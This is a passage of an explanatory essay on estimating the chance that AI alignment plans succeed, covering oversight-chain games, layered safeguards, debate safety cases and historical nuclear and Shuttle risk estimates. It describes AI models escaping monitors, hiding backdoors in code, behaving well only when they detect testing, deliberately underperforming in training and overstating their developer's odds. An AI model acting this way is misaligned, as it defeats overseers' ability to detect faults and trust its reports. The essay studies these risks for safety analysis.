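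The hard end of the scale has also become less clear. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. P versus NP is still open, but calling a problem as hard as a famous open problem no longer implies that it will take decades of work.

### When AI does the work

Every record so far describes projects that people carried out, but developers expect AI systems to do much of the alignment research. If those systems work much faster than people, records of railways and student theses that finished late may no longer apply.

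Several results from 2026 support this. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in October that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. For example, verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. In July the engineer Jarred Sumner described how Claude, with one engineer supervising, had translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

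These are large reductions in how long work takes, but the record of overruns measures actual time against planned time. If planners expect AI to finish a job in a week and it takes two, the job has overrun by the same proportion as one that was planned for a year and took two. OpenAI's four-year goal already assumed that an automated researcher would do much of the work, so a forecaster who shortened the four years to allow for AI would count the same speed-up twice.

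A list of published successes also omits the failures, so it doesn't show the success rate. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which makes the success rate about 9 percent. That is a remarkable result for mathematics, where any solved problem is welcome. But a developer that needs to solve one particular problem by a deadline would want to know the rate for problems like that one.

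The bigger difficulty is that alignment has no test like those for proofs and translated programs when a system is smarter than its overseers. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof automatically, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. Programmers can check a translated program by comparing its results with the original's on the same inputs. But as evhub explains, people have no reliable way of finding out the right answer when a system's actions are too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Making thousands of attempts could then make things worse, because it would select for whatever looks best to the overseers, including methods with faults they can't see.

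A checker also tests only the property someone has written down. One property proved in the Anthropic project is that certain single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Nobody knows how to state "this system will never try to take control" that precisely.

Still, researchers can check some alignment work by testing it on deliberately misaligned models, and AI systems could run those tests very quickly. evhub supports handing research to AI for reasons like this, but argues that people must keep working on the hard problems themselves. evhub's reasons include that developers have to align the automated researcher first, and that it may need more time than a race allows.

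The uncheckable part of the work limits how much AI can speed up a plan. With a median ratio of 1.5, the four-year plan would typically take six years. If half of that work is easy to check and AI does it 20 times faster, while the other half takes as long as before, the total is 3 + 3/20, or about 3.2 years, which is less than a twofold speed-up. If five years are still available and the spread is unchanged, the chance of finishing in time rises from 38 to 78 percent.

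But AI also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, which brings the deadline closer. If the five years shrink to two and a half, the chance falls to 35 percent, slightly below where it started. It could fall further, because capability research is easier to hand over to AI than the half of alignment work that nobody can check. Developers can often measure capability gains with automatic tests.

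## Calculating the chance from a model of the plan

A company that can't find similar past projects can still break its plan into parts, estimate the chance that each part works, and calculate the chance that the whole plan works. Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor meltdown this way because there have been too few meltdowns to estimate it from past cases alone. The calculation also has to account for how the parts affect one another, which is often harder to get right than the estimates for each part.

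### Rating overseers and the AIs they oversee

Many developers hope to supervise superhuman AI through a chain of weaker AIs, an approach called nested scalable oversight. People check one AI, which oversees a slightly stronger one, and so on up the chain. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often such a chain would work.

They treat each link as a game between a "Guard", the overseer, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the chance that the Guard wins is

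1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* and *H* are the two players' ratings at that game. Equal players each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11.

A model's rating at a particular game is different from its general ability. To measure general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected weak models to be unable to play at all, then skill to rise in a straight line with general ability, and finally to level off once a model plays perfectly. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The researchers then fitted curves to four games that resemble oversight:

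- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly the Mafia member (the Houdini).
- In *Debate*, a judge (the Guard) decides which of two debaters is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a harmful fault in a program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In *Wargames*, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides who won.

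A chain holds only if every Guard in it wins, so the researchers multiply the Guards' chances of winning. Adding links makes each game easier for the Guard but means more games must be won. Suppose the AI that people want to control is 1,000 points above the one they trust, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that a Guard would be 800 points better at the game than a Houdini of equal general ability. With one link, the Guard is 200 points behind and wins 24 percent of the time. With two links of 500 points, each Guard is 300 points ahead and wins 85 percent of the time, so the chain holds 72 percent of the time. The best chain has six links and holds 86 percent of the time. Extra links help much less if the game favours the Guard less. If the Guard's advantage at equal ability is only 200 points, even the best chain holds only about 3 percent of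 the time.

The table gives the results for the four games when the gap in general ability is 400 points and the chain has the best number of links.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Wider gaps reduce these chances further. The result for Debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Somewhat more encouragingly, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in every game except Backdoor Code. Stronger Houdinis won that game more often only because more of their sabotaged programs worked; they were no better at hiding the fault.

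### What the games leave out

The researchers extrapolated the 400-point results by assuming that the fitted lines continue beyond the models they tested. The models listed in their forum post with the same title have ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two are more than 274 points apart. The highest-rated was a version of GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. A model can describe a clever escape to a narrator without being able to carry one out, and the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The Debate results assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might work together to fool the judge. The researchers also tested each link separately. In a real chain, an overseer that has been fooled may pass the problem on to the next link, so the chance that the whole chain works may not equal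 the product of the links' chances.

The largest omission is alignment. The researchers instructed every Houdini to try to win, so the results estimate how well oversight works when the AI is trying to defeat it. To get the chance of losing control, a company would have to multiply the chance that oversight fails against such an AI by the chance that its own AI tries to defeat oversight. If those chances were 90 percent and 30 percent, the chance of losing control would be 27 percent.

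### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark calls the chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI the Compton constant. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after hearing how unlikely it was to ignite the atmosphere. Engels and colleagues, who include Tegmark, suggest that more realistic games could one day be used to estimate the constant.

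The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark had done such a calculation and found a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Neither the article nor the main text of the study shows this calculation. In three of the four games, oversight failed 86 to 91 percent of the time. This is close to Tegmark's number, but neither source connects the two.

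If the 90 percent does come from the games, it applies to an AI that is 400 points ahead of its overseers and certain to try to escape. A superintelligent AI would probably be much further ahead, which would raise the risk, but it might not try to escape, which would lower it. Tegmark told the Guardian that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". By that standard, he should also publish the working behind his own number. Without it, readers have little reason to give the number more weight than similar personal estimates.

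The constant covers a single test of oversight. If a developer faces such a test at regular intervals, and one failure means losing control for good, the chance of still having control after a time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = [1 − *p*]^(*t*/*τ*),

where *p* is the chance of failure in each test and *τ* is the time between tests. With a 1 percent chance of failure every month, the chance of keeping control for five years is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. It reaches 50 percent after five years and nine months. If the tests came every three months instead, with the same 1 percent chance each time, the five-year figure would be 82 percent. Engels and colleagues conclude that reducing how often the risk arises could matter as well as reducing *p*.

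The formula assumes that *p* is known and constant. More capable AI might raise it, and better methods might lower it. Uncertainty about *p* also changes the answer. Suppose a company thinks the monthly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of keeping control for five years is now 63 percent, because control is much more likely to last if the risk is low.

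### Chains of steps

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known calculation of AI risk as a whole. He split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

1. It becomes feasible to build AI systems that can plan and act well enough to be dangerous (65 percent).
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them (80 percent).
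3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive (40 percent).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in very harmful ways (65 percent).
5. They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good (40 percent).
6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the estimate to about 10 percent.

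Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start instead from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each fails given that the earlier ones have failed. "Destroyed" includes a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy lasting thousands of years.

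The table shows five of their examples. The last column is calculated from their figures and, of the columns, is the closest to the chance that an alignment plan fails.

| Outlook | Chances that barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed | Humanity is destroyed | Alignment and oversight both fail, if powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
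| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6.25% | 25% |
| Trusts alignment most | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% | 30% |
| Trusts a ban most | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 65.6% | 81% |

The moderate optimist puts the chance of destruction at only about 6 percent, mostly because they assume a 75 percent chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives. A company trying to build such AI can't count on that, so the relevant figure for its plan is the 25 percent in the last column.

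Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk of destruction is probably at least 5 percent. Even someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that barriers or a ban will stop powerful AI has to be 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5 percent. The arithmetic is right, but it can't show how confident anyone should be. The strong optimist and the pessimist disagree by a factor of nine about each way of surviving, and multiplying turns this into a factor of 6,561 for the chance of destruction.

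### Does multiplying bias the answer?

Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about a 50 percent chance, which made Trump's chance of getting through all six about 2 percent, but Trump won the nomination.

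The example shows how the method can fail, although a single surprise doesn't prove that 2 percent was wrong. A candidate who survives the first four stages is stronger than expected, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50 percent. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and to adjust the later probabilities to match. They are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, and they often forget that the same result can happen in other ways.

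The bias can make an alignment plan look either too likely or too unlikely to work, depending on whether the forecaster splits failure or success into steps. Someone who divides success into nine necessary steps and gives each an 80 percent chance will conclude that success has a 13 percent chance. Dividing failure in the same way gives failure a 13 percent chance too, although the two chances should add up to 100 percent. Carlsmith divided catastrophe into steps, so if his figure for the chance of catastrophe is biased, it is probably too low. The list of eight conditions for Google's plan divides success into steps, so multiplying their probabilities could easily give too low a chance of success.

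A survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which Bates entered in a 2022 essay contest, gives some idea of the size of the bias. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, and for the chance of each of six steps leading to one. The direct answers averaged 23.2 percent, and the product of the average answers for the steps was 18.7 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 percent. Multiplying gave a lower answer in both groups, as the critics would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. The survey can't show which answer is closer to the truth, since direct estimates can be biased too. A forecaster can make both estimates and treat a large difference as a sign that one of them needs more work.

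### When every step is uncertain

Bates's main argument concerns how uncertain people are about each step. To show the effect of this uncertainty, Bates drew one survey answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 percent, while roughly one in 20 was 50 percent or more. Their geometric mean, an average that gives much more weight to small values than the ordinary mean, was 1.6 percent. Bates presents this as the best estimate of the risk, in place of 18.7 percent.

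The results cluster at the low end because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Four steps at 60 percent and a fifth at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent doesn't raise the product.

Bates is right about the shape of the distribution, but the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of the simulations, not the geometric mean of 1.6 percent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is 0.2 percent. Their probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean, 10.1 percent, which is the number they should use for a bet. The geometric mean is 2 percent, and someone who bet at those odds would expect to lose money. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulations stayed close to the original estimate, as it should when a simulation draws the answers for each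 step independently. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme answers. If one simulation gave exactly zero, the geometric mean of all 5,000 would be zero. Bates had changed answers of 0 percent to 1 percent, which prevented this.

The simulation draws the answer for each step separately, so it can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing a misaligned AI. But someone who is pessimistic about one is probably pessimistic about the other. If the answers are correlated in this way, keeping each person's answers together would raise the ordinary mean above 18.7 percent.

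A developer whose plan has many uncertain steps might report a 20 percent chance of success while thinking that the true odds are most likely below 5 percent, with a smaller chance that they are very good. The 20 percent figure is the right one for deciding whether to go ahead now, but the spread of possible odds shows how much the developer could gain by first finding out whether the true odds are low or very good. Bates recommends spending much more on this kind of research.

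### Safeguards that fail together

Layered safeguards have the same structure as the survival stories, because disaster follows only if every layer fails. If a developer has four safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the probability that all four fail is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each layer's failures have a common cause, a single fault that defeats all the layers at once. An AI's ability to tell when developers are testing it might be such a fault, since the AI could then behave well in every test. The common cause occurs with a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The chance that the layers all fail separately adds only 0.095^4, or about 0.00008. The total chance of failure is about 1 in 200, about 50 times what the developer would calculate by assuming independence.

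| Share of failures with a common cause | All four layers fail | All eight layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| 20% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

Doubling the number of layers makes almost no difference once 5 percent of failures share a cause. Sam Bowman's description of defences as "largely-independent" therefore omits the most important number, since "largely" could mean 99 percent or 80 percent independent.

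A developer could try to measure the shared part by testing its safeguards against deliberately misaligned models and recording how often all the other layers fail when one does. To be 95 percent confident that the share is below 5 percent, it would need about 60 failures of a layer with no joint failure among them. That number is practical, but the tests would cover only faults that the test models have. A more capable AI could find a weakness common to all the layers that none of the test models could exploit.

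### Which claims need a probability

A safety case, the structured argument that some developers have promised to write for advanced systems, has a similar problem. It depends on many claims, and if it needs all of them, one false claim breaks it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer trains the AI by having two copies debate a question and rewarding the winner, which should make honest answers the best strategy. The argument has four main claims.

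| Claim | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can. | The AI might deliberately avoid good moves so that training doesn't reinforce them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out. |
| An AI that debates this well gives wrong answers no more often than some limit. | Judges may share biases, and a false argument may be too complicated for either debater to find the flaw. |
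| The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit while the company uses the AI. | The developer has to keep training the AI during use, which isn't enough protection when a few errors could do great harm. |
| The AI can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate. | The remaining errors could be coordinated. |

For simplicity, Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they say a real safety case should preferably state its claims as probabilities. The second claim would then need two numbers, for example "we are 90 percent sure that the AI is wrong less than 1 percent of the time". They don't supply such numbers, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument from the sketch. They left some of the places for evidence blank, including the one for their view that deliberately avoiding good moves is the main way for training to go wrong. They call that view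 "mostly a hunch".

If each of the four claims had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 66 percent chance of being true. To be 99 percent sure of the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.75 percent sure of each claim. Each claim also depends on smaller claims.

An AI can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so on these estimates the chance that it is safe is at least 66 percent. Buhl and colleagues also suggest combining several independent arguments. Two arguments that each have a 66 percent chance of being right would give an 88 percent chance that at least one is right, but only if no single mistaken assumption could make both wrong.

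The step from a low error rate to safety may be the hardest to put a number on. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The AI values the other three settings exactly as people do but rates the crash highest. Although it values 75 percent of the settings correctly, it will choose the crash if it is powerful enough to get what it wants. Cross and colleagues prove that when there are finitely many possible outcomes and people consider none of them perfect, a single wrongly valued outcome can be enough to cause disaster.

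The proof shows that such an AI could pass a test of its error rate, but not how likely that is. It also concerns an AI whose power to shape the world grows without limit. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to an isolated AI whose computers the company regularly resets, and they conservatively assume that every error has the worst possible effect. That makes their fourth claim much easier to defend, but a probability for this safety case would have little bearing on a far more capable AI with wider access.

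### Getting the numbers from experts and models

Somebody still has to supply a probability for each part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this, which the nonprofit SaferAI developed using AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example. The researchers split an attack into steps and ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if attackers have an AI that can do tasks up to a given difficulty. For each step, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasoning while experienced forecasters question it, and then revise their answers. The researchers combine the revised answers.

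A computer then draws values from these ranges many times and multiplies them along the steps. In each round, it takes all the values from one expert, so that person's optimism or pessimism affects every step. This avoids mixing different experts' values, as Bates's simulation did. If several steps depend on a common cause, such as a skilled attacker, the researchers can add that cause to the model as a separate factor that affects all of them.

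One model of this kind can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model. They had it play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, explain its reasoning and give estimates, which they averaged. When they based the estimates on two different tests of the same ability, the results differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. The language model's estimates also closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but nobody has enough data on real attacks to check whether they are accurate. The check on human judgement was small, with one expert reviewing 12 estimates and objecting to all three that the researchers had falsified.

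Murray and colleagues leave out routes to harm they haven't thought of and assume that alternative routes are independent. They also say that they probably underestimate rare, extreme losses. These gaps would matter more for an alignment plan, where the main concern is an unlikely, extreme loss. Using AI to make the estimates would add another problem, because a misaligned model has a reason to overstate the chance that its developer's plan will work.

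Murray and colleagues intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Experts estimating the risk of cyberattacks can start from how often attacks succeed without AI and adjust that rate. They would have no such starting point for a plan to control superhuman AI, so their estimate for each step would depend much more on their judgement.

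## How risk estimates for new machines have turned out

The natural way to check calculations like these is to see how earlier ones turned out. Physicists and engineers estimated the dangers of the first atomic bomb, nuclear power stations and the Space Shuttle before anyone had much experience with them. There is now enough experience to roughly compare those estimates with what happened.

### Igniting the atmosphere

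In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion, a reaction in which light nuclei join and release energy. The reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere if it produced energy faster than the hot air lost it. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton.

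Writers disagree about the odds said to have reassured Compton. The Guardian and Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, give slightly less than one in three million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give less than 3 in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

The figure comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959 for a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to both Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* and *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Buck's article gave it as three in a million. Compton said this was the most risk he would accept and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. "One in three million" is probably a garbled version of this, and 3 in 100,000 may just be a misplaced decimal point.

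Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the detailed calculations, and he wrote in 1976 that igniting the air was "simply impossible". An article in Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotes match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that Compton apparently never corrected the story, though he could easily have done so. Compton may well have named a limit, but no surviving calculation seems to give a probability to compare with it.

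The physicists calculated an energy balance. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set it out in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first bomb test, although work on the problem had started in 1942. For each temperature, they compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy the air would radiate away. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei react about as readily as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank to a factor of about two at the highest temperatures, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air that much. They ended the report by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

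Later checks gave the same result. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a calculation at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory that assumed nitrogen was far more reactive than it is and modeled a 375-megaton explosion in it. In the calculation, the fusion died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy.

The physicists could answer this question without an exact number because they only had to show that the losses were larger than the gains, even on assumptions worse than reality. They were much less sure how large the explosion would be. Their guesses in a betting pool ran from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT, and the actual yield was about 21,000 tons.

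The test's outcome is weak evidence for any of the figures attributed to Compton, because even if the risk had been 1 in 100, the test would still have had a 99 percent chance of going well. Confidence that the risk was negligible has to come from the physics.

### Castle Bravo

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but objects to how they checked it. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the people checking wanted to build the bomb. Ord argues that a second team should have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead.

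A later mistake at the same laboratory supports this objection. The designers of the hydrogen bomb that the United States tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it contributed more energy than the other kind. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Ord notes that the designers knew more about fusion than their predecessors and had spent much longer on this calculation than their predecessors had spent on whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

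Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions would not have prevented this error, because the designers had left out the reaction that mattered. The 1946 report had the same weakness, and acknowledged a "distant" possibility that the atmosphere could burn in some less simple way that it had not analysed.

### Reactor meltdowns

In 1975, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It was the first full calculation of the risk from nuclear power stations. The team listed sequences of events that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance that each pump, valve or operator would fail, and combined the estimates. They put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought the true figure could be about five times higher or lower.

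In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method and recommended using it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The commission stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

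American reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years when the meltdown happened (one reactor running for a year is one reactor-year). If the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year was right, the chance of a meltdown that early was only about 2 percent. But no other American power reactor has had one in the nearly five decades since. The total is now one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the study's figure would give about a 22 percent chance of at least one in that time. The American record is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year.

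The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That is five times the study's estimate, at the edge of its margin of error. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team had analysed two American plants and Chernobyl was a very different design. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, and counting accidents instead of cores lowers the rate to about one per 6,700 reactor-years. Including smaller partial meltdowns, such as two at Saint-Laurent in France, would raise it.

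The study did better at identifying what could go wrong. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. The study was weaker on events that disable many systems at once. In March 1975, a few months before the study came out, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled much of the emergency equipment. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. Layers of AI safeguards are hard to evaluate for the same reason, because a common cause could make several of them fail at once.

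Regulators also set looser limits for reactors than people sometimes suggest. Engels and colleagues cite an American standard of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Stuart Russell's figure of one in a hundred million, which he described as in line with reactor requirements, is 10,000 times stricter. The two figures measure different things, though, since a core can melt without killing anyone, as happened at Three Mile Island.

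### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

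NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*. The chance of losing two or more was 39 percent if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

*Challenger*'s last launch was only the Shuttle's 25th, so the engineers had little data from the Shuttle itself. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the decision to launch *Challenger* with decisions about AI, notes that there were no large statistical trials to draw on. But earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, were a good reference class. A range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 of their flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Allowing for design faults that engineers find and fix early, Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might get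 it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no people. Because the Shuttle did, they said, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Managers also misread warnings. On some flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. On one flight it had burned a third of the way to the depth at which a ring would fail, and managers called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so the damage showed that they didn't understand the joint. The "safety factor" in the energy balance for the atmosphere, by contrast, was the ratio of losses to gains in a process that the physicists had worked out in detail.

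Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early shuttle flights. In 2011, a retrospective NASA estimate put the risk of disaster at roughly 1 in 9 per flight at the start of the programme and about 1 in 90 by the end. If the risk was 10 percent on each of the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had an 8 percent chance of completing them all safely. It may have been lucky, or the later analysts may have overcorrected and put the early risk too high.

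An AI developer could easily make the managers' mistake by treating the promise "We would never release a system that wasn't safe" as an estimate, which would give a very high probability of success.

### When the argument may be wrong

Castle Bravo and the Reactor Safety Study both suggest allowing for the chance that a risk calculation is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. A safety report, they argue, can only give the probability of a catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The full probability is

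P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 10 percent. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so improving the calculated risk from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

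The table shows the total for the same one-in-a-million claim on other assumptions.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 0.1% | Risk if flawed: 10% | Risk if flawed: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |

As evidence of how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though mostly small ones. Long arguments offer more chances for mistakes. A safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State, used about 30 steps to conclude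 that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 percent.

That argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature without destroying the planets and stars we can see. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion a year.

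So a flawed safety argument doesn't mean that a machine is dangerous, and the risk if the argument is flawed is usually the hardest number to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the Large Hadron Collider, for which one physicist spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment contains an error. That makes 10⁻⁴⁰ meaningless as an estimate of the total risk but doesn't show that the risk was large. Most physicists would have thought the collider safe without any report. Experts disagree about how dangerous a superhuman AI would be if the argument for its safety failed, so they would choose different columns of the table.

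Ord and colleagues divide flaws in risk estimates into three kinds. The calculation can contain a slip, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model can leave something out, as with the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb test. Or the underlying theory can be wrong. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay keeps its interior hot. Careful checking can find slips and some omissions, but it is much less likely to find a gap in the theory. Such gaps may be the greater danger for alignment, because researchers have no established theory of how advanced AI systems form their goals.

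Adding a second, independent argument that also has a 1 percent chance of being flawed lowers the total risk in the worked example from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had this structure, with three arguments: that they would evaporate, that any stable ones would probably carry an electric charge and so would have destroyed stars if they were dangerous, and that even stable, uncharged ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

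The correction matters most for claims of very high safety. A developer that gives its plan a 70 percent chance of success has already admitted a lot of doubt. If there is a 20 percent chance that the developer's reasoning is flawed, and the plan has a 40 percent chance of working if it is, the overall chance of success falls only to 64 percent.

### How many trials it takes

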